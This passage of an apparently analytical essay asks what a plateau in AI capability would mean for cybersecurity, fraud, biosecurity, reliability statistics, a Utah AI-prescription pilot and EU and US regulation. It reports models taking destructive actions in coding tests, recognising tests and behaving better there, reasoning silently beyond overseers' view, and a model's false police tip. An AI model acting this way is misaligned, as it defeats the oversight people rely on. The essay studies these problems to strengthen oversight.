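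Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation of why governments neglect resilience also weakens their case somewhat. Resilience takes legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a few companies with one order. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to get better at ordinary policymaking, but if governments don't, giving up restriction could leave people with neither protection.

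The case for restriction is strongest where one misuse could be catastrophic, because a developer cannot recall a model after publishing its weights. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose that developers publish weights only when there is credible evidence that they can manage the risks. They warn that the lack of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety. Waiting has drawbacks, since open models let people keep their data private and do research that closed models don't allow. But a developer that waits too long can still publish later.

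Suppose 10,000 people or groups had a model that could help them cause a catastrophe, and each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of trying and succeeding. The chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years would be 9.5%. With only 100 such users, it would be 0.1%. Keeping the model from all 10,000 for the first year would, by itself, reduce the ten-year risk only to 8.6%. If governments used that year to make success ten times less likely, the risk would fall to 0.9%.

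A delay is therefore valuable mostly for what people do with it, which favours resilience as the main long-term policy. Restricting more open models with strong hacking abilities would achieve little, because such models are already in circulation. But in biology, screening can still stop people from obtaining the materials, so withholding the weights of the most capable models seems worth the drawbacks until that screening works.

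## Would defenders catch up with attackers?

Once open models catch up, attackers and defenders have much the same AI. Both can use it to search programs for flaws, which attackers want to exploit and developers want to fix. Who gains more from ten years of searching depends on how many flaws exist, how fast programmers add new ones and how many users install the fixes.

### Why attackers gain first

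Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, modelled this kind of search. In their model a program has N flaws, nobody adds any more, and each side finds more of them as it spends more effort. The two sides search independently, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. If the attacker finds A flaws and the defender finds D, then on average:

**flaws that only the attacker has found = A × (N − D) ÷ N**

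Suppose a program has ten flaws, and attackers and defenders search equally hard. The last column below assumes that each side has an equal, independent chance of finding each flaw.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Average number only the attacker has found | Chance the attacker has at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2 | 18% |
| 10% | 0.9 | 61% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 94% |
| 90% | 0.9 | 61% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 9% |
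| 100% | 0 | 0% |

When attackers and defenders each find only a few of the flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so more searching by both sides mostly helps the attacker. Once each side finds more than half of the flaws, more searching helps the defender, who has already fixed most of what the attacker finds. Garfinkel and Dafoe get the same pattern for ground invasions, because a defending army leaves gaps in its line until it is large enough to cover the whole border.

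Large programs have far more than ten flaws. If a program had 1,000 and each side found 99% of them, the attacker would still have about ten to use that the defenders had missed. Defenders of such a program would be safe only once they had found almost all of its flaws.

Defenders do better if they and attackers tend to find the same flaws. Such overlap used to be rare. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI's effects on software security, cites an estimate that other people rediscover only about 5.7% of secretly held flaws each year. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that automated tools may overlap more than human searchers do, and the overlap should be larger still if attackers and defenders use the same open-weight models. But defenders would need to scan more than once. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested whether AI scanners could rediscover real flaws that AI had found before. The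 scanners could find most of them, but no single run did, and four scans found roughly 12 to 20 more flaws per model than one.

### What happened at Firefox

The web browser Firefox has had decades of security testing, so it is a good way to see how many flaws AI can still find. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22. Anthropic says Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws Mozilla fixed in 2025. In April, Mozilla fixed 271 more flaws that an early version of the stronger Claude Mythos Preview had found.

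Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can now find them all. Attackers used to benefit from flaws that automatic tools missed but a skilled person could find with months of work. Mozilla reports that Mythos Preview could find every kind of flaw that people can, and found none that a top human researcher could not have found. Firefox's programmers build it in separate parts so that people can understand it, so it is unlikely to contain many flaws that people could not find. Mozilla sees a risk that AI-written code will become too complex for people to follow, in which case flaws could multiply as fast as AI finds them.

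Mythos Preview had not found every flaw in Firefox. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber had found another 81, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). If each new model exposes flaws that earlier ones missed, the list of findable flaws can keep growing as long as models improve, and could start to shrink once they stop. This is an inference, since AI has not yet stopped improving for long enough to test it. The list might also take a while to start shrinking. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes its results partly to better models and partly to better ways of steering and combining them, and those methods could keep improving for years after models stop.

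### Are discoveries slowing down?

Discoveries of security flaws across all software were still speeding up in late 2026. Lbath and colleagues counted 39,638 CVE records, the public entries for known flaws, in the first ten months of 2025 and 89,749 in the same months of 2026. Among flaws whose age was known, people reported severe ones at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often from July to October 2026 as in 2025. A nearly complete search would find few old flaws, and Lbath and colleagues see no sign that the supply is running out.

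Firefox's own figures are hard to interpret. Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026) reports that the late October version fixed 167 flaws, none of them critical. That is fewer than the 271 in April, but Mozilla has released new versions more often since September, which lowers the number per version. It has also begun to publish a separate notice for each memory flaw its staff find instead of grouping them, which raises the number. Braun and Kerschbaumer warn in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (2026) that such counts are not a reliable measure of security.

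Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, proposed a better test in *Approaching zero bugs?* (2026). If tools were finding nearly every flaw, the only ones left to report would be those programmers had added recently, so the age of newly found flaws should fall towards zero. Stenberg concluded, "We are not close," because that age had not started to fall at curl as of April.

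The number of flaws at curl has stayed high since then. The April release fixed eight. In his newsletter of 12 June, Stenberg counted 18 waiting for the next release. The October release fixed 24, according to the issue of 16 October, and the issue of 5 December listed 19 for the release due that week. The four releases total about 69 flaws, while Stenberg had guessed in April that the whole year might bring nearly 50. There are weak signs that the worst flaws are becoming rarer. In the issue of 14 November, Stenberg considered only five of 45 findings from an Anthropic scanner to be real security flaws, and all 25 findings in a later batch were low severity. But Anthropic had also recently found a high-severity flaw in curl.

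These figures all come from a year when AI was improving quickly, so they cannot show what would happen if it stopped improving. Older research gives some idea, but its findings are mixed. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) describes a study of the operating system OpenBSD in which reports of flaws in the original code became significantly less frequent over seven and a half years and 15 releases. A study of two web servers, Apache and IIS, found that discoveries of flaws continued at a roughly steady rate.

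New code would keep the number of flaws from reaching zero. Suppose a program starts with 1,000 flaws that current AI could find. Programmers add 100 a year, and at the end of each year the maintainers have fixed half of all the flaws present. The program has 550 flaws left after one year, 128 after five and 101 after ten. Most of the drop comes in the first five years, and after that the maintainers do little more than keep up with new mistakes. If AI helped the programmers write three times as much code with the same rate of mistakes, the number would settle at about 300 instead of 100.

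### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

That example assumes that maintainers can always fix half of the flaws, however many there are, but many maintainers cannot. Pesoli and Errico (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, argue that the bottleneck has moved from finding flaws to checking reports, writing fixes and releasing them. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models the result as a queue. If reports arrive faster than staff can handle them, the backlog grows, staff judge each report less well, and known flaws stay open longer.

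How flaws are reported seems to strongly affect whether they get fixed. Lbath and colleagues found that maintainers had fixed only 5% to 26% of the flaws that outsiders reported in bulk, but 58% to 94% of those reported by programmes that selected their reports carefully or worked inside the owner's own process. The reports also differed in quality and severity, which could explain some of the gap. Median repair times in one large disclosure programme have stayed between 96 and 119 days every year since 2016, so vendors have at least not slowed down under the extra load.

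Even Firefox's well-funded team spent 27% of its engineering effort on security fixes in November 2026, up from about 10% a year earlier, according to the Taiwanese report *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026). Smaller projects have less capacity to spare. In October, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) described curl's key maintainers as overloaded and announced that the project would handle less serious flaws in public, partly so that more people could help. Volunteers came forward, many of them using AI, and by late November curl had accepted code from more than 200 people that year, a record.

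A plateau would give maintainers time to clear the backlog. They could also prevent whole classes of flaw instead of finding them one at a time. Many serious flaws come from mistakes in how a program uses memory, and some newer programming languages prevent most of these mistakes. Lbath and colleagues report that memory mistakes made up 76% of the flaws in Google's Android system in 2019 and under 20% in 2025, after Google moved to such languages for new code.

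### Organisations that patch late

A software fix protects only the people who install it. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) describe organizations that run old software, employ few security staff and install fixes slowly as "trailing-edge organizations." They cite a British government survey in which 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used a login check besides a password, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

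Murphy and Stone explain that this neglect made some financial sense while skilled attackers were scarce. If breaking into a firm earns $5,000 but takes $10,000 worth of a hacker's time, the firm is fairly safe however poor its defences. If an AI agent can do the same work for $50, that firm and thousands like it become worth attacking. Companies generally raise their security spending only after an attack, so many would be attacked before they improved their defences.

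In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a flaw stops being useful to the attacker as soon as the defender finds it. But when firms patch late, a flaw can become more useful to attackers once a fix is published, as happened with the Windows worms. AI makes it quicker to turn a published fix into an attack. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could do this with some recent fixes for Firefox and Windows. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had done it with Firefox fixes before users received them. By fixing more flaws, careful companies could therefore give attackers more ways into computers where the fixes have not been installed.

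Automatic updates would help, though perhaps less than people hope. In research cited by Lbath and colleagues, they reached half of the vulnerable machines in 27 days, while updates that users had to install took 41. Over ten years, most firms would replace their office computers at least once and could choose ones that update automatically. Hospitals and factories often keep expensive machines for more than ten years, and some of those machines will never receive another fix. Their owners would have to disconnect them from the internet or protect them some other way.

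### The attacks of autumn 2026

Attackers appear to have gained ground in the last months of 2026. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that attacks had risen markedly since September, as criminals combined automated tools with cheap open models or resold access to closed ones, CyberScoop reported on 24 November. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in spring, according to Nippon.com. In December the FBI warned that attackers had been using AI against essential services around the world since at least October, Newsweek reported.

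These reports fit the early part of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve, where extra effort on both sides helps attackers more, but they do not prove that AI caused the whole increase. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* had already warned that a rise in recorded attacks can come partly from better detection. Lbath and colleagues found no source that attributed a measurable share of break-ins to AI agents. They also found that attackers were no quicker to exploit newly published flaws, but they covered only flaws published up to mid-July, before the autumn increase.

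The British agency considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not a new kind of attack. It said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. If so, organisations' neglect of known flaws is a bigger immediate problem than unknown flaws. Organisations could correct that within ten years if they acted.

### Several weak defences instead of one strong one

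Organisations can also protect themselves against flaws that nobody has found, by making an attacker get past several defences in a row. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, a paper for a workshop on the economics of security, calculates how many they would need:

**chance of at least one break-in = 1 − (1 − p^n)^N**

Here p is the chance that an attack gets past any one defence, n is the number of defences and N is the number of attacks. With ten defences that each fail 43% of the time, the chance that at least one of five attacks gets through is 0.1%. If the number of attacks grew a millionfold, to five million, adding 17 defences would keep that chance below 0.1%. Each tenfold increase in attacks requires about three more defences.

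Lohn also considers attackers who learn from failure. Suppose 100,000 of them face 15 defences, each defence takes an average of 20 attempts to break, and each attempt has a 5% chance of being detected. The chance that any attacker gets through undetected is below 5%. Doubling either the number of defences or the chance of detection per attempt would cut the chance of an undetected break-in to around one in 100 million.

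These results depend on the defences being independent, which is hard to achieve. If a single stolen administrator's password let attackers skip ten of the 15, each attacker would have a 0.8% chance of getting past the other five undetected, and with 100,000 attackers a break-in would be practically certain. Extra defences also cost money and slow down ordinary work. Lohn's calculation is encouraging for banks and large technology companies, which can afford many separate defences and people to watch them, but less so for a small firm with a password and a virus scanner. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025), an earlier review of arguments on both sides, found no single answer to whether AI would favour attack or defence.

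### Fraud

Fraud works by deceiving people, so defenders have no list of software flaws to fix. In early 2024, criminals took about $25 million from the engineering firm Arup without needing a flaw in its computers. They used AI to imitate senior colleagues on a video call with an employee in Hong Kong, who then sent them the money.

Garfinkel and Dafoe leave phishing, in which criminals trick people by message, to future research, but their analysis of missile attacks may be a useful guide. A ship fires missiles at incoming ones, and each shot may miss. If both sides fire twice as many, twice as many get through, and the defender never reaches full coverage. Fraud could follow the same pattern. If criminals send a million messages, filters stop 99% of them, and one in 1,000 of the rest finds a victim, there are ten victims. With ten times as many messages, and filters that handle the extra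 volume but are no more accurate, there would be 100.

Defenders do better if they concentrate on the payment, which a criminal cannot avoid. Lohn points out that phishing can go only as fast as its human victims respond, and that defenders can slow the process by delaying transfers or requiring a person's approval. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most people who are tricked into making a payment, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks share the cost, so both have a reason to stop suspicious payments.

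In ten years, other countries could adopt similar rules, and companies could routinely confirm unusual payments by calling a number they already have. During a plateau, imitations of voices and faces would stop getting better, so staff training would stay up to date for longer. Criminals would still invent new stories and look for people who had not heard the old ones. Losses per attempt could fall a long way, but total losses might not if attempts became almost free and criminals made many more of them.

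### Biology

Biological attacks are harder to counter than computer break-ins, because people can't be immunised as quickly as software can be updated. The first Covid vaccine approved in a Western country came almost 11 months after the virus's genome was published. Defence therefore has to begin with making the materials for an attack harder to get, and continue with early detection and protective supplies.

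Companies that make synthetic DNA can compare each order with the genes of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Partial coverage achieves little, because if nine suppliers out of ten screen their orders, an attacker can go to the tenth. But there are few suppliers, so complete coverage is a realistic aim. Ten years should be enough for the main producing countries to make screening compulsory, test suppliers with fake orders and extend the rules to the desktop machines that let laboratories make DNA themselves.

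Early detection helps because outbreaks grow exponentially. If infections double every four days, an outbreak discovered three weeks sooner will have about one thirty-eighth as many infections. Health agencies could gain some of that time by routinely testing sewage and air travellers for unfamiliar genetic material, which they could do without knowing in advance what an attacker might use.

Protective equipment has to be ready in advance, and it expires. The United States used much of its stock of high-grade masks in the 2009 flu pandemic and had not replaced most of them when Covid arrived. Many masks would expire during a ten-year plateau, so governments would have to replace the stock or invest in factories that could start production quickly. Masks, sewage testing and faster vaccine production also work against natural epidemics, so governments have a reason to pay for them even if no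 attack comes.

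## What can overseers learn from an AI system that stops changing?

Engineers can estimate how often a system fails by watching it work for a long time, but the estimate applies only to the system they watched. When a developer replaces a model, some or all of the old record may no longer apply. In 2026 the leading developers released new models every few months, but if AI stopped improving, regulators and customers could watch the same model for years.

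### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on a fixed share p of its tasks, and one failure doesn't make another more likely. The chance that it completes n tasks without failing is:

**chance of no failures = (1 − p)^n**

To find out how high p could plausibly be after a clean record, statisticians look for the failure rate that would give only a 5% chance of such a record. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

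**95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ n**

The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate after 300 tasks without a failure. The true rate could still be zero, but a system with a failure rate above 1% would have less than a 5% chance of completing all 300 tasks without a failure.

Showing that the failure rate is below one in a million therefore takes three million tasks without a failure. The table assumes that a system does 10,000 tasks a day and never fails.

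| Time the same version stays in use | Clean tasks | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 90 days | 900,000 | 1 in 300,000 |
| 300 days | 3 million | 1 in 1 million |
| 10 years | 36.5 million | About 1 in 12 million |

If the developer replaces the model every 90 days, nobody can use one version's record alone to show that its failure rate is below about 1 in 300,000, no matter how many years the replacements continue.

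A failure weakens the bound, but the record is still useful. The bound is about 4.7 ÷ n with one failure and 6.3 ÷ n with two. But if the developer repairs the fault, the repaired system is a new version, and strictly speaking its record starts from zero.

Someone also has to check that the tasks were free of failures. If reviewers notice only a fifth of failures, a record of n tasks with no known failures gives an upper bound of 15 ÷ n on the failure rate, so three million apparently clean tasks show only that the rate is below 1 in 200,000. An organisation could easily count failures as successes. Anthropic, for example, took more than two months to discover its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police.

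### How much of the old record still counts

A new version often has a lot in common with the one before, so evidence from the old version is usually still relevant. Suppose a developer counts half of the evidence from the previous version, a quarter from the version before that, and so on. With 900,000 clean tasks per version, the total approaches 1.8 million, which gives a bound of 1 in 600,000. To reach 1 in a million, the developer would have to reduce the weight by only 30% for each earlier version, instead of by half.

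Any particular percentage is hard to justify. In the coding tests described earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 took destructive actions about twice as often as the newer Claude Mythos Preview. If the rate had roughly doubled between the two models instead of halving, the older model's record would have been badly misleading.

Companies can already avoid this problem by keeping the same version of a model for as long as its developer offers it, but they miss out on better models. In a plateau, they would give up much less by keeping one version long enough to collect a long record. They would still change the system's instructions, its tools and the filters around the model, however, and any of these changes could affect the failure rate. A company that wanted ten years of evidence would have to keep all of them fixed, or at least record every change.

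### Utah's acne prescriptions

A medical pilot in Utah shows how a regulator can loosen supervision as evidence builds up. In October 2026, Nolla Health began offering adults in the state acne prescriptions written by AI. Patients answer questions and scan their faces from five angles, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin. It must refuse or refer anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne.

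In a Utah pilot of AI-issued prescriptions, two doctors approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. The AI then prescribes directly, and a doctor reviews every case afterwards until the pilot reaches 500 patients. After that, doctors check a sample. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes monthly checks of at least 10% of cases, while ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a weekly sample.

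If no failures occurred, the first 100 cases would show that the failure rate was below about 3%, and 500 cases would lower that limit to 0.6%. That may be enough for mistakes such as choosing a weaker cream than a doctor would, but it helps little with rare harms. If a treatment caused a serious reaction in one patient in 10,000, there would be a 95% chance of seeing none among 500 patients.

To move to the next stage, Nolla's AI must agree with doctors in at least 95% of cases. An AI with five disagreements in 100 cases would pass, but its true disagreement rate could be as high as about 10%. An AI that doctors disagreed with 8% of the time would have an 18% chance of passing on its first 100 cases.

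When a doctor disagrees with the AI, the AI is not always wrong, because doctors also disagree with each other. In its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the Utah office expects companies to publish the AI's disagreement rate next to the rate between human reviewers. In another pilot, a company called Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions. Early data that the State of Utah presented from that pilot showed clinicians agreeing with the AI as often as with each other.

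The AI must also have missed no "hard stops", the cases it has to refuse or refer. The only useful test cases are patients who should trigger one. Suppose five of the first 100 applicants are pregnant and the AI correctly stops all five. Five cases are so few that it could still miss up to 45% of pregnant applicants in the long run. If it were tested on 300 invented pregnant patients and correctly refused them all, that maximum would fall to 1%. Utah has independent auditors stress-test the hard stops.

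Once doctors check only a sample, evidence about hidden mistakes builds up slowly. If the AI wrote 1,000 prescriptions a month and doctors checked 100, they would need 30 months of reviews without a failure to show that the failure rate was below 0.1%. Utah allows a pilot to run for three years at most, including extensions. Doctors would learn of visible harm sooner, because they also review every case where a patient reports a side effect.

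### Should an update restart the schedule?

Suppose Nolla replaced its model after the 500th patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires the company to follow the proposal that the state approved, and all parties must sign any change to it. Whether a new model counts as a change depends on how precisely the proposal describes the old model.

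The most cautious rule would send the model back to the first stage after every update. The two stages in which doctors see every case last at least four and eight weeks, or 84 days together, so a company that updated its model every 90 days would have lighter supervision for at most six days between updates. It might put off useful repairs to avoid starting again. Ignoring updates would be worse, since a model that no doctor had supervised could be put to use on the basis of another model's record.

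A cheaper check would be to run the new version on stored cases and have doctors look at every case where its choice differs from the old version's. The new version can make a mistake only where the old version made the same choice, and so the same mistake, or where the two versions differ. This gives:

**new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + share of cases where the versions differ**

Suppose the old version had no failures in 500 cases and the new one made the same choice in all 500. The old version's failure rate and the rate at which the two versions disagree would then each be below about 0.6%, with 95% confidence. The new version's failure rate is at most the sum of these two rates, so it would be below about 1.2%. Confidence in that total is only at least 90%, because either bound could be wrong. The comparison would take little of the doctors' time, but it would cover only patients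 like those in the stored cases.

A sensible rule would let small updates pass with this comparison and a few weeks of full review, and send a new underlying model back to the first stage. Utah has already made a similar decision about medicines. Doctronic's AI could originally move to lighter supervision after 250 prescriptions in total, but it now needs 250 in each group of medications. A good record with one model should likewise not be enough for its replacement. Utah also has a procedure for returning to full review, which a severe adverse event triggers automatically.

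### Failure rates too low to test

For some uses, even ten years would be too short. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to be shown to be as safe as human drivers. The United States has about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars twelve and a half years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would require about 100 deaths, and therefore 8.8 billion miles.

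Aircraft designers face a harder problem, since some critical systems must fail less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) showed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that if engineers know only that a program has run for a certain time without failing, it has only about an even chance of running for the same time again. They would need roughly a billion hours of operation without failure, or 114,000 years, to have even odds of another billion.

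Combining several fairly reliable programs, so that the system fails only when all of them do, doesn't solve this problem, as Butler and Finelli (1993) explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. The reliability calculation works only if the programs fail independently, and proving that they do would take as much testing as proving the reliability of the whole system. There is already good evidence that AI models don't fail independently, since models from different developers often make the same mistakes.

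Overseers can gather evidence about AI faster than about aircraft because people can use a very large number of copies at once. A service that does ten million tasks a day completes three million in just over seven hours. But the public bears the risk while overseers collect evidence from use. After n tasks without a failure, a failure rate at the upper bound would produce about three failures in the next n tasks. A company that processes small invoices could accept three failures and safely double its work each time its record doubled. If one failure could shut down a power grid, three would be far too many, and overseers would need some other reason to trust the system, such as a physical limit on what it can do.

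### When the users change but the system doesn't

The rule of three also assumes that future tasks will resemble past ones. Suppose an acne app makes the wrong choice for 0.1% of patients with acne, but for 10% of those with another rash. If 2% of patients have another rash, the overall failure rate is 0.3%. If the app becomes popular and that share rises to 20%, the failure rate rises to 2.1%, even though the model is the same.

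Overseers can watch for this kind of change by comparing each month's patients with those in the record. They could then bring back full review for any group that used to be rare. With enough cases, they could also calculate a separate bound for each group.

Attackers are a harder problem because they look for tasks that a model fails at. A clean record on ten million honest invoices is almost no evidence that the agent will correctly handle one that a thief has written to trick it. Companies can pay testers to look for such tricks first, but if the testers find none, that shows only that finding one was too hard for them.

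### Models that behave differently in tests

Good behavior in tests may be weak evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere if the model can detect that it is being tested. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model sometimes wrote that a situation looked like a test. When researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to recognizing tests, the model misbehaved more often in some of them. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about safety research, cites this work as an influential example of what looking inside a model can achieve.

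Suppose a model fails on one task in 1,000 in ordinary use but never fails when it recognises a test. Three million test runs without a failure would suggest a failure rate below one in a million, but the true rate would be 1,000 times that. Records from real work avoid much of this problem, but they are weak evidence about situations that rarely occur there, such as a chance to move all of a company's money instead of paying one invoice.

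Testers can make their tests more realistic, as Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reports for Petri 2.0, an automated tool for testing models' behaviour. But models that keep improving may also get better at noticing what is artificial about a test. If a model stayed fixed, testers could spend years removing the clues it uses to recognise tests. They could also copy real tasks into tests and check whether the model behaved the same way in both.

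### Looking inside a model

Overseers would depend less on waiting for rare failures if they could see why a model made each choice. Interpretability is the study of a model's inner workings, especially its activations (the numbers it computes while processing a request).

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into understandable parts and working out how the parts interact. This has proved difficult, and the team now puts more effort into work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months, as Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team changed its priorities partly because models have misbehaved on real computer systems and investigators need to know why. Newer models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people can learn less by reading what they write. Lindsey reports that Claude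 Mythos 5.2 is much better at this silent reasoning than earlier Claude models. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar move towards practical problems in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025).

A plateau would ease some of this pressure. Models that stopped becoming more capable would probably also stop getting better at silent reasoning, and researchers could study one model for longer than a few months. But even with more time, they might not be able to explain a model completely. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced how the smallest version of GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, selects which of two names should end a sentence. This one skill involved 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the parts that move information between words. The models of 2026 are far larger and have a vast number of skills.

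Better monitors for a particular model seem more achievable. Researchers have had some success in translating a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools. Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. If the model stayed fixed, researchers could measure the monitors' reliability as they would any other failure rate. If a monitor caught all of 3,000 planted examples of one kind of misbehaviour, its miss rate for that kind would be below about 0.1%. If the model changed, researchers would have to repeat the measurement.

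Some of this work would carry over to the next generation of models. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved tool for reading the concepts a model represents partway through its calculations. To build it, researchers measure how small changes in a model's activations affect its later calculations, then average the results over many pieces of text and discard most of the noisy ones. The resulting numbers fit only the model they measured, but the code is public, so other researchers can repeat the process on another model.

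A tool rebuilt for a new model may not work as well as it did on the old one. People could learn a lot from the written reasoning of one generation of models but less from that of the next, because the newer models wrote down less of what mattered. A tool for reading activations could similarly lose accuracy if later models represented their plans differently.

Researchers could test for this weakness during a plateau, because several developers would eventually have models of similar ability built in different ways. A team could perfect a tool on one model, rebuild it for the others by a fixed procedure, and measure how much accuracy it lost. A tool that worked only on the original model would be unlikely to work on the next generation. One that worked on all of them would have a better chance, but it would still be untested on a more capable model.

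## Would laws, standards and insurance catch up, or would attention fade?

Legislators, standards committees, courts and insurers work slowly. A technical standard takes years to negotiate, a lawsuit can take as long to reach a final appeal, and an insurer needs a record of losses before it can set a sensible price. In 2026 they have to deal with a technology that changes several times a year. Andrew Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, complained in a statement published by Capitol Releases that AI "moves faster than any law can keep up with". If AI stopped improving, laws could keep up, but politicians might lose interest in making them.

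### Reducing harm without changing the AI

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ask how people can reduce the harm from a given AI capability at a given level of spread. During a plateau, reducing that harm would be most of the problem, because the capabilities would already exist and almost anyone could access them through open-weight models.

Bernardi and colleagues' framework follows a harm through five stages. A developer creates a capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes initial harm, and wider damage follows. Restrictions on AI act at the first two stages, and adaptation acts at the other three through measures they call avoidance, defence and remedy.

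One risk is a faked recording of a candidate released just before an election. To prevent this, a legislature can make election interference a crime, and social media companies can require proof that each account belongs to a real person. To keep voters from believing a fake that is released anyway, cameras and editing software can attach a record of each recording's origin, and platforms can label or remove fakes. If voters believe the fake and doubts arise about the result, an impartial investigation can restore some trust, and in an extreme case the government can hold the election again. Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have all rerun elections, though Bernardi and colleagues advise caution about doing so.

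The effects of these measures multiply. If avoidance, defence and remedy each halved the damage, an eighth would remain. But if people then made ten times as many fakes, the total damage would be a quarter higher than at the start.

Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which institutions assess the risks, choose and carry out responses, measure the results, and start again. A country that votes every four or five years could complete this cycle two or three times during a plateau without election fakes becoming more convincing. While AI is improving, each campaign can bring fakes that are new to voters and detection software.

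Putting a known response into practice can take a long time. Governments took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood its dangers. Cars are a more hopeful case. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a post by one of the framework's authors, notes that road deaths began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing. Seat belts, airbags, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving all helped. But by then Americans had been driving in large numbers for about half a century.

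### Europe's delayed rules

The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024. Its strictest requirements for permitted uses apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help employers choose staff or help the police. Companies were supposed to comply from 2 August 2026, but the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed that date because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. These amendments have been in force since 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley.

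Standards matter because authorities presume that a company following an official European standard meets the legal requirement that standard covers (Galisai, 2026). The standards were due by August 2025, according to Smith's newsletter. When they were delayed, the two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, adopted exceptional measures that let them skip the final vote on a draft if members had approved it at the previous stage, and deal with any remaining comments in the next edition (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025).

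Digital Policy Alert records that the first standard took legal effect on 14 October 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a quality management standard, covering how a company organises and documents its work. The wider set will also cover risk management, cybersecurity and logging.

| Date | High-risk rules |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Original start |
| 2 December 2027 | New start for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software |
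| 2 August 2028 | New start for AI built into products, such as lifts |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older systems intended for public authorities |

If a ten-year plateau began now, the rules for stand-alone systems would apply for about nine of those years. Standards committees would also find their work easier. Galisai gives several reasons why AI is hard to standardise, including that systems change during their life and that testing methods are immature. Both problems would shrink if models stayed the same, although a model's answers would still vary from one attempt to the next. Committees could correct their hurried first editions and then, as Galisai recommends, write separate thresholds for each industry.

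But the amended Act has a gap that a plateau would make much larger. It exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. The exemption extends to new copies, so a company that lawfully sells one unit of a hiring system before 2 December 2027 can keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements. This matters less while AI is improving, because competition pushes companies to redesign their products. In a plateau, a company could sell the same design until 2036. It would also have a reason to put off useful repairs, in case a regulator counted them as a significant change. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline.

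### American bills and the courts

The United States has no comparable federal law. Eleven AI bills had passed committee by September 2026 without reaching the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the three most serious proposals for regulating the most capable models. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stricter state laws.

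| Proposal | Who would test the models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before releasing a model |
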